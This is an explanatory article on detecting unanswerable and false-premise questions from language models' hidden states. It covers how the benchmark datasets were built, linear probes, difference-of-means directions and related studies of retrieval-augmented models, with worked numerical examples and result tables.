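# Detecting unanswerable and false-premise questions from a language model's hidden states

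## What makes a question unanswerable, and how can a model's hidden state be read?

An unanswerable question is one that has no valid answer, or none that the available information supports. Language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT, write text by predicting one small piece after another, and they often answer such questions fluently anyway. Since 2023, several research groups have trained simple detectors on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a question. These detectors often separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones, even when the model goes on to answer. The method requires access to the hidden states, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers fixed in training) anyone can download. Most of the evidence also comes from models with 2 to 31 billion parameters.

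### Four grounds of unanswerability

A question can lack an answer for several reasons, called grounds of unanswerability. Sometimes a passage lacks the fact needed to answer the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) pairs a paragraph on American conservation law with the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, which presumably had a name, but doesn't give the name. A careless reader will answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the paragraph mentions straight after the treaty.

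Some questions are unanswerable because they leave out necessary information. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find the total. If Eric has *e* points, Mark has 1.5*e* and Samanta has 1.5*e* + 8, so the total is 4*e* + 8, which can't be reduced to a number because the problem doesn't give *e*.

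"How many eyes does the sun have?" has a false premise, which is a false assumption built into the question. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, define false premises by writing facts as triples of subject, predicate and object. The question assumes the triple (sun, has, eyes) and asks only for a quantity. Because the triple is false, no quantity is a correct answer. "Does the sun have eyes?" has no false premise because it asks whether the same triple is true, and the answer is no.

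Finally, known-unknowns are questions that nobody can answer definitively. One example from *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"

These questions need different remedies. A longer passage would settle the treaty's name, one more number would settle the points, and the stock question can be answered in ten years. No added fact would make the question about the sun's eyes answerable, so the helpful response is a correction. For this reason, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) argue in *CREPE* that questions with false premises do have an answer, namely a statement of what is wrong. In one of their examples, someone asks how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. That person needs to hear that the two forces act on different bodies, not that the question is unanswerable. Abstention, the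 behaviour that researchers want from a model on all these questions, therefore has to include corrections as well as refusals and "I don't know".

### How researchers built the datasets

A detector learns from labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions. It can use any consistent difference between the two classes, even one unrelated to answerability, so it matters where the unanswerable questions came from and which answerable questions the researchers compared them with.

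The treaty question comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset for which Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write 53,775 unanswerable questions about existing paragraphs. Each question had to be on the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. The workers also saw answerable questions about the same paragraph, which encouraged them to write in the same style. When the researchers checked 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand, they found that 7 were answerable, so even a perfect detector would seem to make some mistakes.

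Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, each with an article in which annotators marked the paragraph that answers it. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, turned it into a test of answerability. For answerable examples, they showed the model the marked paragraph. For unanswerable ones, they showed it another paragraph from the same article, which a sentence-comparison model had rated closest in meaning to the question. The unanswerable label is therefore correct only if the annotators didn't miss an answer in that other paragraph.

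Slobodkin and colleagues also adapted *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that chains simple questions into longer ones. *ConRAG* (2026) quotes the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", which requires finding the place before the currency. To make questions unanswerable, Slobodkin and colleagues removed the support for a link in the chain and put a paragraph on a similar subject in its place. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) later refined this method by using minimal pairs, which are answerable and unanswerable examples with almost identical text. Each question appears in both classes, and only the paragraph for the missing link changes.

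Another difficulty with all these passages is that a model may have learned the missing fact in training. *RepLiQA* (2024) reduces that risk by using reference documents that models have not been trained on. Under its guidelines, annotators had to tie each question to details of one document and take the answer only from that document.

The usual way to make an unanswerable math problem is to edit an answerable one. For their dataset UMWP, Sun and colleagues asked two annotators to edit school-level word problems until they had no unique solution, and kept an edit only if three volunteers all judged the result unanswerable. The dataset has 2,600 answerable and 2,600 unanswerable problems. In about half of the unanswerable ones a key quantity is vague ("some emails"), and in about a third it is missing. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used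 OpenAI's o3-mini to edit competition problems and called the resulting dataset SUM. One original problem asks about subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015; the edited version replaces these with "some positive integers", so the answer can't be calculated. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the edits and judged 86.93% correct. They also verified a smaller test set of 246 problems by hand.

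Hu and colleagues built FalseQA by having twenty annotators write 2,365 false-premise questions and then change each one as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, a request to list software developed by Edison was changed to ask about Bill Gates. CREPE, by Yu and colleagues, contains about 8,400 questions that people asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and roughly a quarter have a false premise. Annotators identified these by reading the most upvoted comment under each question. CREPE's questions are more natural than FalseQA's, but they aren't paired with true-premise versions, and Yu and colleagues concede that people can reasonably disagree about what a questioner assumed. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses FalseQA and adds questions about animals, medicines and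 countries whose names came from a name generator, so that no training text can describe them.

SelfAware and KUQ, the two datasets of known-unknowns, are built similarly. For SelfAware, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gathered 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. For KUQ, Amayuelas and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 3,437 questions. Both groups then took answerable questions from existing quiz and reading datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. The answerable and unanswerable questions therefore come from different sources and differ in wording, so a detector can easily separate them by wording rather than by answerability.

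The datasets do not match the four grounds exactly. About 15% of KUQ's unanswerable questions rest on a false assumption. Some of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are arithmetic problems with too many variables, and more than a quarter of the sample that Yin and colleagues categorised are matters of taste, such as whether one would rather visit space or the bottom of the sea. UMWP includes a question about triangles with a height and width of zero, which looks more like a false premise than a missing quantity. Kamiński and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only four of KUQ's six categories: the future, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals.

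### From text to hidden states

Current language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In models of the size in question here the list usually has a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of several dozen layers, and each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text: at each position, a head assigns weights to other positions and brings back a weighted mixture of what their vectors contain. One head might, for example, carry information from "1937" to "treaty". A small network then processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that it received:

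$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention}_t^{(\ell)} + \text{network}_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$. A 40-layer model produces 8,000 hidden states for a 200-token text, and anyone building a detector has to choose which to read.

In most current models, attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at a given token can contain information only about that token and earlier ones. When a question follows a passage, the last position of the prompt is the first place where one hidden state can combine information from the whole passage and the whole question. The model has not begun its answer at that point, so a detector that succeeds there uses something the model computed from the prompt alone. In a chat model, this position is usually not the question's final word, because the software adds a short marker that opens the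 model's turn. Kamiński and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of that complete prompt.

The hidden state can also be read at the first generated token. Once the model has picked a first word and taken it in as input, the hidden state at that word also reflects the choice. If the word is "Unfortunately", a detector needs almost no information about the question. The term "first generated token" can be ambiguous, though. Slobodkin and colleagues say they read this token, but they also describe their representations as coming after the model has encoded the question and before it decodes the answer, which makes their position close in role to the end of the prompt. Two of their three models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, also have separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the output, so the positions do not correspond exactly to those in a current chat model.

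Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so their hidden states can also be read at many later positions. These later states can be more informative because the model has had more computation in which to detect what is missing from the question. But they also encode the text the model has written so far. If that text already includes the sentence "the problem does not give Eric's score", a detector may only be picking up that sentence.

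The choice of layer also matters. Slobodkin and colleagues always used the last layer, while Kamiński and colleagues compared all of them. Comparing dozens of layers will turn up a good result by luck, so researchers should choose the layer using different data from the final test.

### Two ways to turn a hidden state into a score

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. The usual choice is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

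$$p(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and constant $b$ to give high probabilities to the examples labelled unanswerable and low ones to the rest. Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on 400 examples of each class. With thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training data, so Kamiński and colleagues added a penalty on large weights and scored each probe on questions outside its training set. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these did no better than chance, which rules out the possibility that the method finds a pattern in any set of labels.

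The language model itself does not change at any point. The probe only reads its hidden states.

The other method is simpler still. Average the hidden states of the unanswerable examples, average those of the answerable ones, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{unanswerable}} - \mu_{\text{answerable}}$$

The result $d$ is the unanswerability direction. A new question's score is $d \cdot h$, the projection of its hidden state $h$ onto that direction (up to a constant factor). Comparing the score with a threshold classifies the question as answerable or unanswerable.

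Suppose, as an invented example, that each hidden state has only two numbers. Three answerable questions give the states (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and three unanswerable ones give (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 4). The means are (2, 2) and (5, 4), so their difference is $d$ = (3, 2). A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the means, (3.5, 3), which is 3 × 3.5 + 2 × 3 = 16.5. A new question with the state (5, 3) scores 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21, which is above the threshold, so the detector labels it unanswerable. Another with the state (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14, which is below the threshold, so the detector labels it answerable. With the threshold at the halfway point, the detector gives each question the label of the nearer mean.

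Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. If one entry of the hidden state varies widely for reasons unrelated to answerability, logistic regression can learn to discount it, whereas the difference of means weights it only by the gap between the two classes' averages. But the difference of means needs no fitting, and it directly shows the average shift in hidden states from one class to the other.

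### Measuring a detector

Suppose A is truly unanswerable and B truly answerable, and there are two harder cases, an unanswerable question C that scores 15 and an answerable question D that scores 18. At the threshold of 16.5, the detector flags A and D. It catches one of the two unanswerable questions, so its recall is 1/2, and one of its two flags is right, so its precision is also 1/2. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.5 here. Lowering the threshold to 14.5 without changing the scores makes the detector flag A, C and D, which raises recall to 1, precision to 2/3 and F1 to 0.8.

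AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unanswerable question scores above a random answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The example has four such pairs. A outscores both B and D, while C outscores only B, so the AUROC is 3/4. AUROC does not measure whether a threshold set on one dataset will suit another, which anyone using a detector in practice needs to know.

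F1 also depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up about 50% of the SQuAD 2.0 test set that Slobodkin and colleagues used, 40% of their MuSiQue set and 69% of their Natural Questions set. A detector that flagged every question would therefore reach an F1 of about 67%, 57% and 82% respectively. An F1 of 85% would beat that baseline by about 28 points on MuSiQue but by only about 3 on Natural Questions. Work on reading comprehension also uses "F1" for a different measure, the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one.

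Human scores roughly indicate how clear-cut the labels are. Volunteers who classified samples of the questions averaged an F1 of 93.16% on UMWP and 84.93% on SelfAware. This suggests that the line between answerable and unanswerable is less sharp for SelfAware's known-unknowns than for UMWP's arithmetic problems. A detector could still score higher than the volunteers, because it can learn the habits of a dataset's makers.

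### Sparse autoencoders, and what decoding leaves open

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand to look for unanswerability. It is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features, out of many thousands available, and then rebuilds the original state from those features alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given feature is most active and try to name what they have in common, perhaps French text or expressions of doubt. To study unanswerability, they can look for features whose activity differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. A feature may have a meaning that a person can check, which is seldom true of a probe's weights. But the rebuilt state is only approximate,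 many features are hard to describe clearly, and the names are the researchers' guesses.

Neither tool shows that the model uses what the tool finds. In the invented example, suppose that the next layer responds only to twice the first number minus three times the second. For question A, with the state (5, 3), that quantity is 1. Adding the whole unanswerability direction (3, 2) moves the state to (8, 5) and raises the detector's score from 21 to 34, but the next layer's quantity is 16 − 15, which is still 1. The higher score indicates much more strongly that the question is unanswerable, yet nothing later in the model has changed. A real model's hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so it can easily hold information that a probe can recover and the later layers ignore.

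Slobodkin and colleagues also distinguish between what a model encodes and what it uses. They tested for use by removing the direction from the hidden states and observing the output. Kamiński and colleagues did not run such an intervention, and they describe their probe results as "decoding claims, not causal ones".

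## Does a model register that a passage lacks the answer?

Slobodkin and colleagues started this line of research in 2023 by asking whether a model that invents an answer has still registered that the passage doesn't contain one. They tested three models trained to follow instructions: Google's Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion), and Meta's OPT-IML (30 billion). They gave each model passages and questions from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. They then checked the models' replies, less probable replies that the models did not output, and the hidden states for signs that a question was unanswerable.

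### Replies with and without a hint

In the regular prompt, the researchers told the model to answer the question from the passage. In a second version, they added a hint to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. For MuSiQue, they used "N/A" instead because it worked better in a trial. They counted replies such as "unknown" and "I don't know" as abstentions and everything else as an attempt to answer. They then calculated F1 for the unanswerable class, ignoring whether the attempted answers were correct.

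The hint raised Flan-T5's F1 on Natural Questions from 5.7 to 85.6. The table gives all the results, alongside those of the probes described below.

| Dataset | Model | Replies, no hint | Replies, hint | Probe on embedding layer, no hint | Probe on last layer, no hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 91.5 | 40.1 | 89.9 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 39.4 | 90.4 |
| | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 48.4 | 82.8 |
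| Natural Questions | Flan-T5-xxl | 5.7 | 85.6 | 23.0 | 86.1 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 42.2 | 87.3 |
| | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.5 |
| MuSiQue | Flan-T5-xxl | 8.2 | 74.7 | 47.4 | 77.5 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 78.3 |
| | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 45.6 | 75.5 |

Some of these gains are less impressive when compared with the F1 for flagging every question as unanswerable. Flan-T5's 85.6 on Natural Questions is only about 4 points above that baseline, and OPT-IML's 54.1 on MuSiQue is about 3 points below it. But Flan-T5 was not abstaining on everything. On the answerable questions in Natural Questions, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 80.0 to 68.2 but remained high. The evidence from SQuAD 2.0 is clearer, because the hint raised Flan-T5's F1 by 54 points and lowered overlap on the answerable questions by only 2 points.

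So these models could often detect that a passage lacked the answer, but by default they answered anyway. How often they said so depended heavily on the prompt. In a trial on a small SQuAD sample, Flan-T5 gave exactly the right reply to 85.0% of questions when the hint used the word "unanswerable" but to only 60.5% when it used "IDK". Adding two worked examples to the hinted prompt, one of them unanswerable, lowered OPT-IML's F1 on MuSiQue from 54.1 to 27.5. A detector that reads hidden states might avoid this sensitivity to phrasing.

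### Replies the model considered less likely

Slobodkin and colleagues next returned to the prompt without a hint and looked at the replies the models had ranked lower. Beam search builds several candidate replies in parallel, keeps the *k* most probable at each step, and normally outputs the top candidate. The researchers instead searched all *k* candidates for an abstention and replaced the top answer with "unanswerable" whenever they found one.

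Widening the beam hardly changed how often the top reply was an abstention, but abstentions appeared more and more often among the lower-ranked candidates. With three candidates, Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 was 50.1 when only the top reply counted and 65.4 when an abstention anywhere among the three counted.

A wider beam will contain more abstentions for any question, so this result is informative only if abstentions appear mainly for unanswerable ones. The next table gives some indication of whether they do. It shows how much the models' answers to answerable questions overlap with the correct answers, before and after applying the relaxed rule.

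| Model | Candidates | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 3 | 91.4 → 91.1 | 77.6 → 76.3 | 74.3 → 73.3 |
| | 7 | 91.7 → 90.3 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 75.0 → 71.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 3 | 90.4 → 88.3 | 67.2 → 66.6 | 70.7 → 65.8 |
| | 7 | 90.6 → 86.4 | 66.8 → 62.2 | 72.9 → 65.5 |
| OPT-IML | 3 | 90.3 → 87.3 | 77.3 → 75.5 | 63.0 → 60.2 |
| | 7 | 91.0 → 85.7 | 76.7 → 68.1 | 64.2 → 55.5 |

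The largest loss in overlap is 8.7 points, so the rule seldom replaced a good answer. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0 with three candidates, it lowered overlap by 2.1 points and raised F1 by 15.3, so the abstentions must have been concentrated among the unanswerable questions. The method is a weak detector in practice, because its F1 of 65.4 is still slightly below the score of about 67 from flagging every question as unanswerable. It is still of interest because it shows that the models' output probabilities for abstention were already higher when the passage lacked the answer, though usually not high enough to rank abstention first.

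### Probing the last layer

The researchers trained a separate last-layer probe on 800 examples for each model and dataset. Without the hint, every probe scored above 75, including those for models that almost never abstained.

Flan-UL2 on MuSiQue is probably the clearest case. Its F1 of 6.8 means that it abstained on roughly 4% of the unanswerable questions, assuming that most of its abstentions were correct. The probe's F1 was 78.3, about 21 points above the baseline of flagging every question as unanswerable. The probe can't have reached that score by recognising when the model was about to abstain, because the model rarely did. The argument is weaker on Natural Questions, where Flan-T5 abstained on only about 3% of the unanswerable questions, but the probe's F1 of 86.1 was just 4 points above the baseline.

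The hint hardly changed the probes' scores. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, the score for Flan-T5 went from 89.9 to 89.4. The one big exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where the score rose from 75.5 to 84.9. In general, the hint changed how the models used the information much more than it changed whether a probe could find it.

With the hint, however, the replies often detected unanswerable questions as well as the probe did. Flan-T5's hinted replies on SQuAD 2.0 scored 91.5, slightly above its probe. The probe did clearly better on MuSiQue, beating the hinted replies by about 3 points for Flan-T5, 11 for Flan-UL2 and 21 for OPT-IML.

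As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before attention adds information from the rest of the text. These probes scored between 15.1 and 48.4, always below the score for flagging everything. This shows that the last-layer probes relied on information the model had computed from the surrounding text. But a single token's embedding contains neither the passage nor the question, so the control can't rule out that the last-layer probes were using the question's wording.

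Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the last-layer states in three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the states vary most. The unanswerable questions that the model answered formed a separate cluster between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it declined to answer. The researchers suggest that this middle position reflects the model's uncertainty.

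Part of this pattern may reflect the word the model is about to write. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so its states should differ when the model is about to write "unanswerable" rather than a name or a date. That would separate the abstentions from everything else even if the model had no general representation of answerability. Comparing answerable questions with unanswerable ones that the model wrongly answered avoids this problem, since the model attempts an answer to both. Those two clusters were also distinct, which agrees with the high probe scores for models that rarely abstained.

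The experiments cover only three models, all of them now old. The probes could find only linearly separable information, so Slobodkin and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on what the models encode. They also reported that the probes worked on datasets they weren't trained on, though less well, and that erasing the probed information from Flan-UL2 made it worse at recognising unanswerable questions.

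### Choosing a direction by its effect on the reply

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) studied the same problem in two newer models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They replaced the trained probe with a difference of means and used a new method to choose which layer and token to read.

The experiments used 4,000 examples from each of SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, half of them unanswerable, with 1,200 for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Every prompt included an instruction to check whether the question could be answered from the passage and to reply "unanswerable" if it couldn't.

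Lavi and colleagues first calculated a candidate direction for every layer $\ell$ and every position $p$ among the marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. Each candidate is the difference of means, $v_{\ell,p}$, calculated from the training examples. A model with 32 layers and five such positions would yield 160 candidates.

To choose among them, the researchers ran the model on the validation questions and added a candidate $v_{\ell,p}$ to the hidden state at its own layer and position. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In both models the word "unanswerable" begins with the token "un", so the probability of "un" as the first token of the reply serves as a quick measure of how inclined the model is to abstain. If $p_i$ is that probability for validation question $i$ after the addition, and there are $K$ questions, the candidate's steering score is

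$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p_i - \log(1-p_i)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the logarithm of the odds of "un" against every other token. Suppose one candidate gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on two questions. The log odds are 2.20 and 0, so its score is their average, 1.10. Another candidate that gives 0.6 on both scores 0.41, so the method prefers the first.

The method keeps the candidate with the highest score. This criterion is slightly odd for a detector, because making the model abstain on answerable questions raises the score as much as making it abstain on unanswerable ones. The score measures how strongly the candidate affects the reply, not whether the two kinds of question project differently onto it. The difference of means makes it likely that they do.

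To score a new question, the method projects its unmodified hidden state, at the chosen layer and position, onto the chosen direction. Lavi and colleagues set the threshold by measuring the share of unanswerable validation questions that each possible threshold caught and the share of answerable ones that it wrongly flagged. They took the threshold closest to the ideal of catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. For example, a threshold that catches 80% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 20% of answerable ones is at a distance of $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$ from the ideal. One that catches 90% and wrongly flags 35% is at a distance of about 0.36, so the method would choose the first.

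### Where the two studies read the signal

Lavi and colleagues' selection procedure chose middle layers in both models. For Llama, it chose layer 16 of 32 and the last position before the reply on all four datasets. For Gemma, it chose layer 26 or 27 of 48 and the same position, except on MuSiQue, where it chose the fourth position from the end. Combining two directions from different layers and positions raised the average F1 by less than one point, so one direction seems to capture most of what this method can find.

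Slobodkin and colleagues, by contrast, probed the last layer. Lavi and colleagues connect their own result with earlier research in which a transformer's lower layers mostly reflected word patterns, its middle layers meaning, and its upper layers the specific task. On that account, a detector in the middle layers is more likely to pick up answerability and less likely to pick up only the next word. But neither study tested this directly. Slobodkin and colleagues had no middle-layer probe for comparison, and Lavi and colleagues chose their layer for its influence on the reply rather than its accuracy as a detector. The two studies also used different models, prompts and positions.

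Even though it was read from a middle layer, the direction chosen in the later study could represent a plan to abstain more than a judgement about the passage. Every prompt included an instruction to say "unanswerable" when appropriate, and the selection favoured directions that make the model say so.

The results on RepLiQA are evidence against the idea that the direction represents only a plan to abstain. Told to abstain where appropriate, Llama did so on only 33.1% of the unanswerable questions and Gemma on 41.9%. The direction flagged 96.1% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 90.7% for Gemma, while wrongly flagging 3.3% and 12.6% of the answerable ones. So at least 63.0% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 48.8% for Gemma were flagged but still answered.

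### How well the direction detects unanswerable questions

Lavi and colleagues compared the direction with a logistic regression probe and with the models' replies to the prompt that invited abstention. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable questions. Since the test sets are balanced, flagging every question as unanswerable would score only 33, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the 2023 study. In this table, each detector was tested on the dataset it was built on. The last column gives the scores for the two models' replies, lower first.

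| Dataset | Llama: direction | Llama: probe | Gemma: direction | Gemma: probe | Replies of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 75.9, 80.3 |
| RepLiQA | 96.4 | 98.1 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 62.3, 68.1 |
| Natural Questions | 78.6 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 75.1, 80.8 |
| MuSiQue | 77.1 | 83.0 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 69.6, 79.2 |
| Average | 83.7 | 86.5 | 82.4 | 87.8 | |

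Within a single dataset, the probe always outperforms the direction, as expected, because it fits its weights to separate the classes. The gap is one or two points on SQuAD 2.0 and 6 to 8 points on MuSiQue. Lavi and colleagues argue for the direction mainly because it performs better on datasets it was not derived from, especially after the threshold is reset.

Prompting scored lower than the direction on average, but RepLiQA widened the gap. On the other three datasets together, the direction averaged about 80 and the replies about 77. The better of the two models' replies beat the direction for either model on MuSiQue, with a score of 79.2, and narrowly beat it on Natural Questions, with 80.8. The probe beat the replies on every dataset, though only narrowly on Natural Questions.

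Answerability should be easier to define on RepLiQA, because the document is the only possible source of the answer. A score of 98 might also be due to annotators wording answerable and unanswerable questions in recognisably different ways, and these results alone can't rule that out.

### What the detector gets wrong

To find out why the direction failed, Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified examples, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions, with equal numbers labelled answerable and unanswerable. They judged that the direction had genuinely failed in 53 of them, and that the dataset's label was wrong in 26.

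In one of those mislabelled examples, the question is where in the body the ileum is located. The dataset labels it unanswerable, but according to the passage, the ileum is the third and final part of the small intestine. The annotators evidently missed this answer, which was in a paragraph they hadn't marked. Of the 25 misclassified Natural Questions examples labelled "unanswerable", 11 had the wrong label.

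In another 12 examples the answer was in the passage, but the passage didn't clearly present it as an answer to the question. One question asks for the top five leadership positions in the House of Representatives, and the passage lists five office-holders who receive special office suites. Six examples had faulty or ambiguous grammar. One asks who was a "MAC agent" when the passage describes an agent of MCA. The example is labelled unanswerable, but a sensible reader might assume a typo and answer. The last three needed the article's title, which the prompt had left out. For example, a reader can't use a passage about industry in "the city" to answer a question about Southampton without knowing which city it describes.

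The 26% figure is the share of wrong labels among the detector's mistakes, and the share in the datasets as a whole is much smaller. The direction misclassified about a fifth of the Natural Questions examples, and 18 of the 50 misclassified examples that the researchers checked had wrong labels. This suggests that mislabelled examples of this kind make up around 7% or 8% of that dataset. The same calculation gives about 3% for SQuAD 2.0.

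Correcting the labels would not necessarily raise the scores by those amounts, because the researchers checked only the cases where the detector and the label disagreed. Some labels may also be wrong where the two agreed, and correcting those would turn apparent successes into failures. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a perfect score on these datasets is neither achievable nor desirable, and that differences of two or three points between methods on Natural Questions mean little.

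### Passages found by a search engine

In both studies, the researchers supplied the passage. Many deployed systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. The search always returns its best matches, even if the collection doesn't contain the answer. The model then has to detect that several passages on the right topic are not enough, even together, to answer the question. MuSiQue is closer to this situation than the other datasets because it uses chains of paragraphs.

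Models often answer even when the passage lacks the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told twelve models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and they refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient ones. Larger models did not always do better, as Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient documents and Qwen3-14B answered 40.7%.

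Letting a model search repeatedly can make it less likely to abstain correctly than a single search does. In tests of 40 configurations, *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models correctly abstained 17.1% of the time on average without retrieval, 56.4% after one search, and 46.4% when they could assess the results and search again. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about an unfamiliar entity after one search, but after further searches it answered using a passage about something else. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the drop, because the repeated searches also involved extra text and a different prompt.

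In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) reports better results than Chen and colleagues did. Three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. The results may differ because of how closely the insufficient passages resembled sufficient ones. Setiawan's models did much worse when he edited a relevant passage to support a false answer. They answered 41.6% of those questions even when explicitly instructed to abstain where necessary. A detector of missing information would probably not help there, because the edited passage does contain an answer, even though it is false.

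Researchers have applied hidden-state probes to related problems in retrieval. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a probe to detect conflicts between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. More accurate probes led to better answers, while a random probe did no better than using no probe, so the benefit came from the probe's information rather than from the extra step itself.

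*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tests whether the retrieved passages support a response that a model has already written. A separate observer model reads the passages, the question and the response, and a logistic regression probe is applied to the observer's middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the response. Because the probe uses only the observer's hidden states, the method also works on responses from closed models. For each of the four observers tested, asking the observer directly whether the passages supported the response gave an AUROC at least 0.166 lower than the probe's. As in the 2023 results, the hidden states revealed more than the same model's stated judgement. However, the method needs a written response, whereas a detector of unanswerability can work before the model writes anything.

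Chen and colleagues judge whether the passages are sufficient before any model answers the question. Their scorer combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. Across six datasets, the scorer ranked a sufficient set of passages above a matching insufficient one 83.7% of the time. When asked directly, a leading commercial model did so 78.4% of the time, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did so 54.0% of the time.

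They also measured how much of this task simple cues could solve, which matters for the detectors tested on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. A classifier that saw only the question ranked SQuAD 2.0 pairs correctly 60.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On MuSiQue, a classifier that saw only the passages was right 75.9% of the time. Whether a passage is sufficient depends on the question, so that classifier must have used some other difference between sufficient and insufficient passages. The MuSiQue probes could have used the same difference, although Slobodkin and colleagues chose their replacement paragraphs by a different method, which may have left different cues.

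## Does a model register that a question rests on a false premise?

A model can detect from the prompt alone that a passage lacks the answer to a question. To detect a false premise, it has to compare the question with what it learned in training. It may never have learned the relevant fact, or it may have learned it and still answer as if the premise were true. In the second case, it resembles the models in the previous section, whose hidden states held information that their replies didn't reflect.

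### Premises that models reject when asked directly

Hu and colleagues found examples of this in 2023, when they asked several models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger, and Jurassic-1, a model of similar size, answered that the two are the same size. When asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, both models correctly answered no, as did the other two models with at least 175 billion parameters. MACAW, which has only 11 billion, answered yes to both questions, so it may not have learned that tigers don't lay eggs.

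The researchers concluded that large models usually have the knowledge but don't apply it. As evidence, they found that training on 256 false-premise examples was enough for models with more than a billion parameters to tell FalseQA's false-premise questions from their true-premise versions with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

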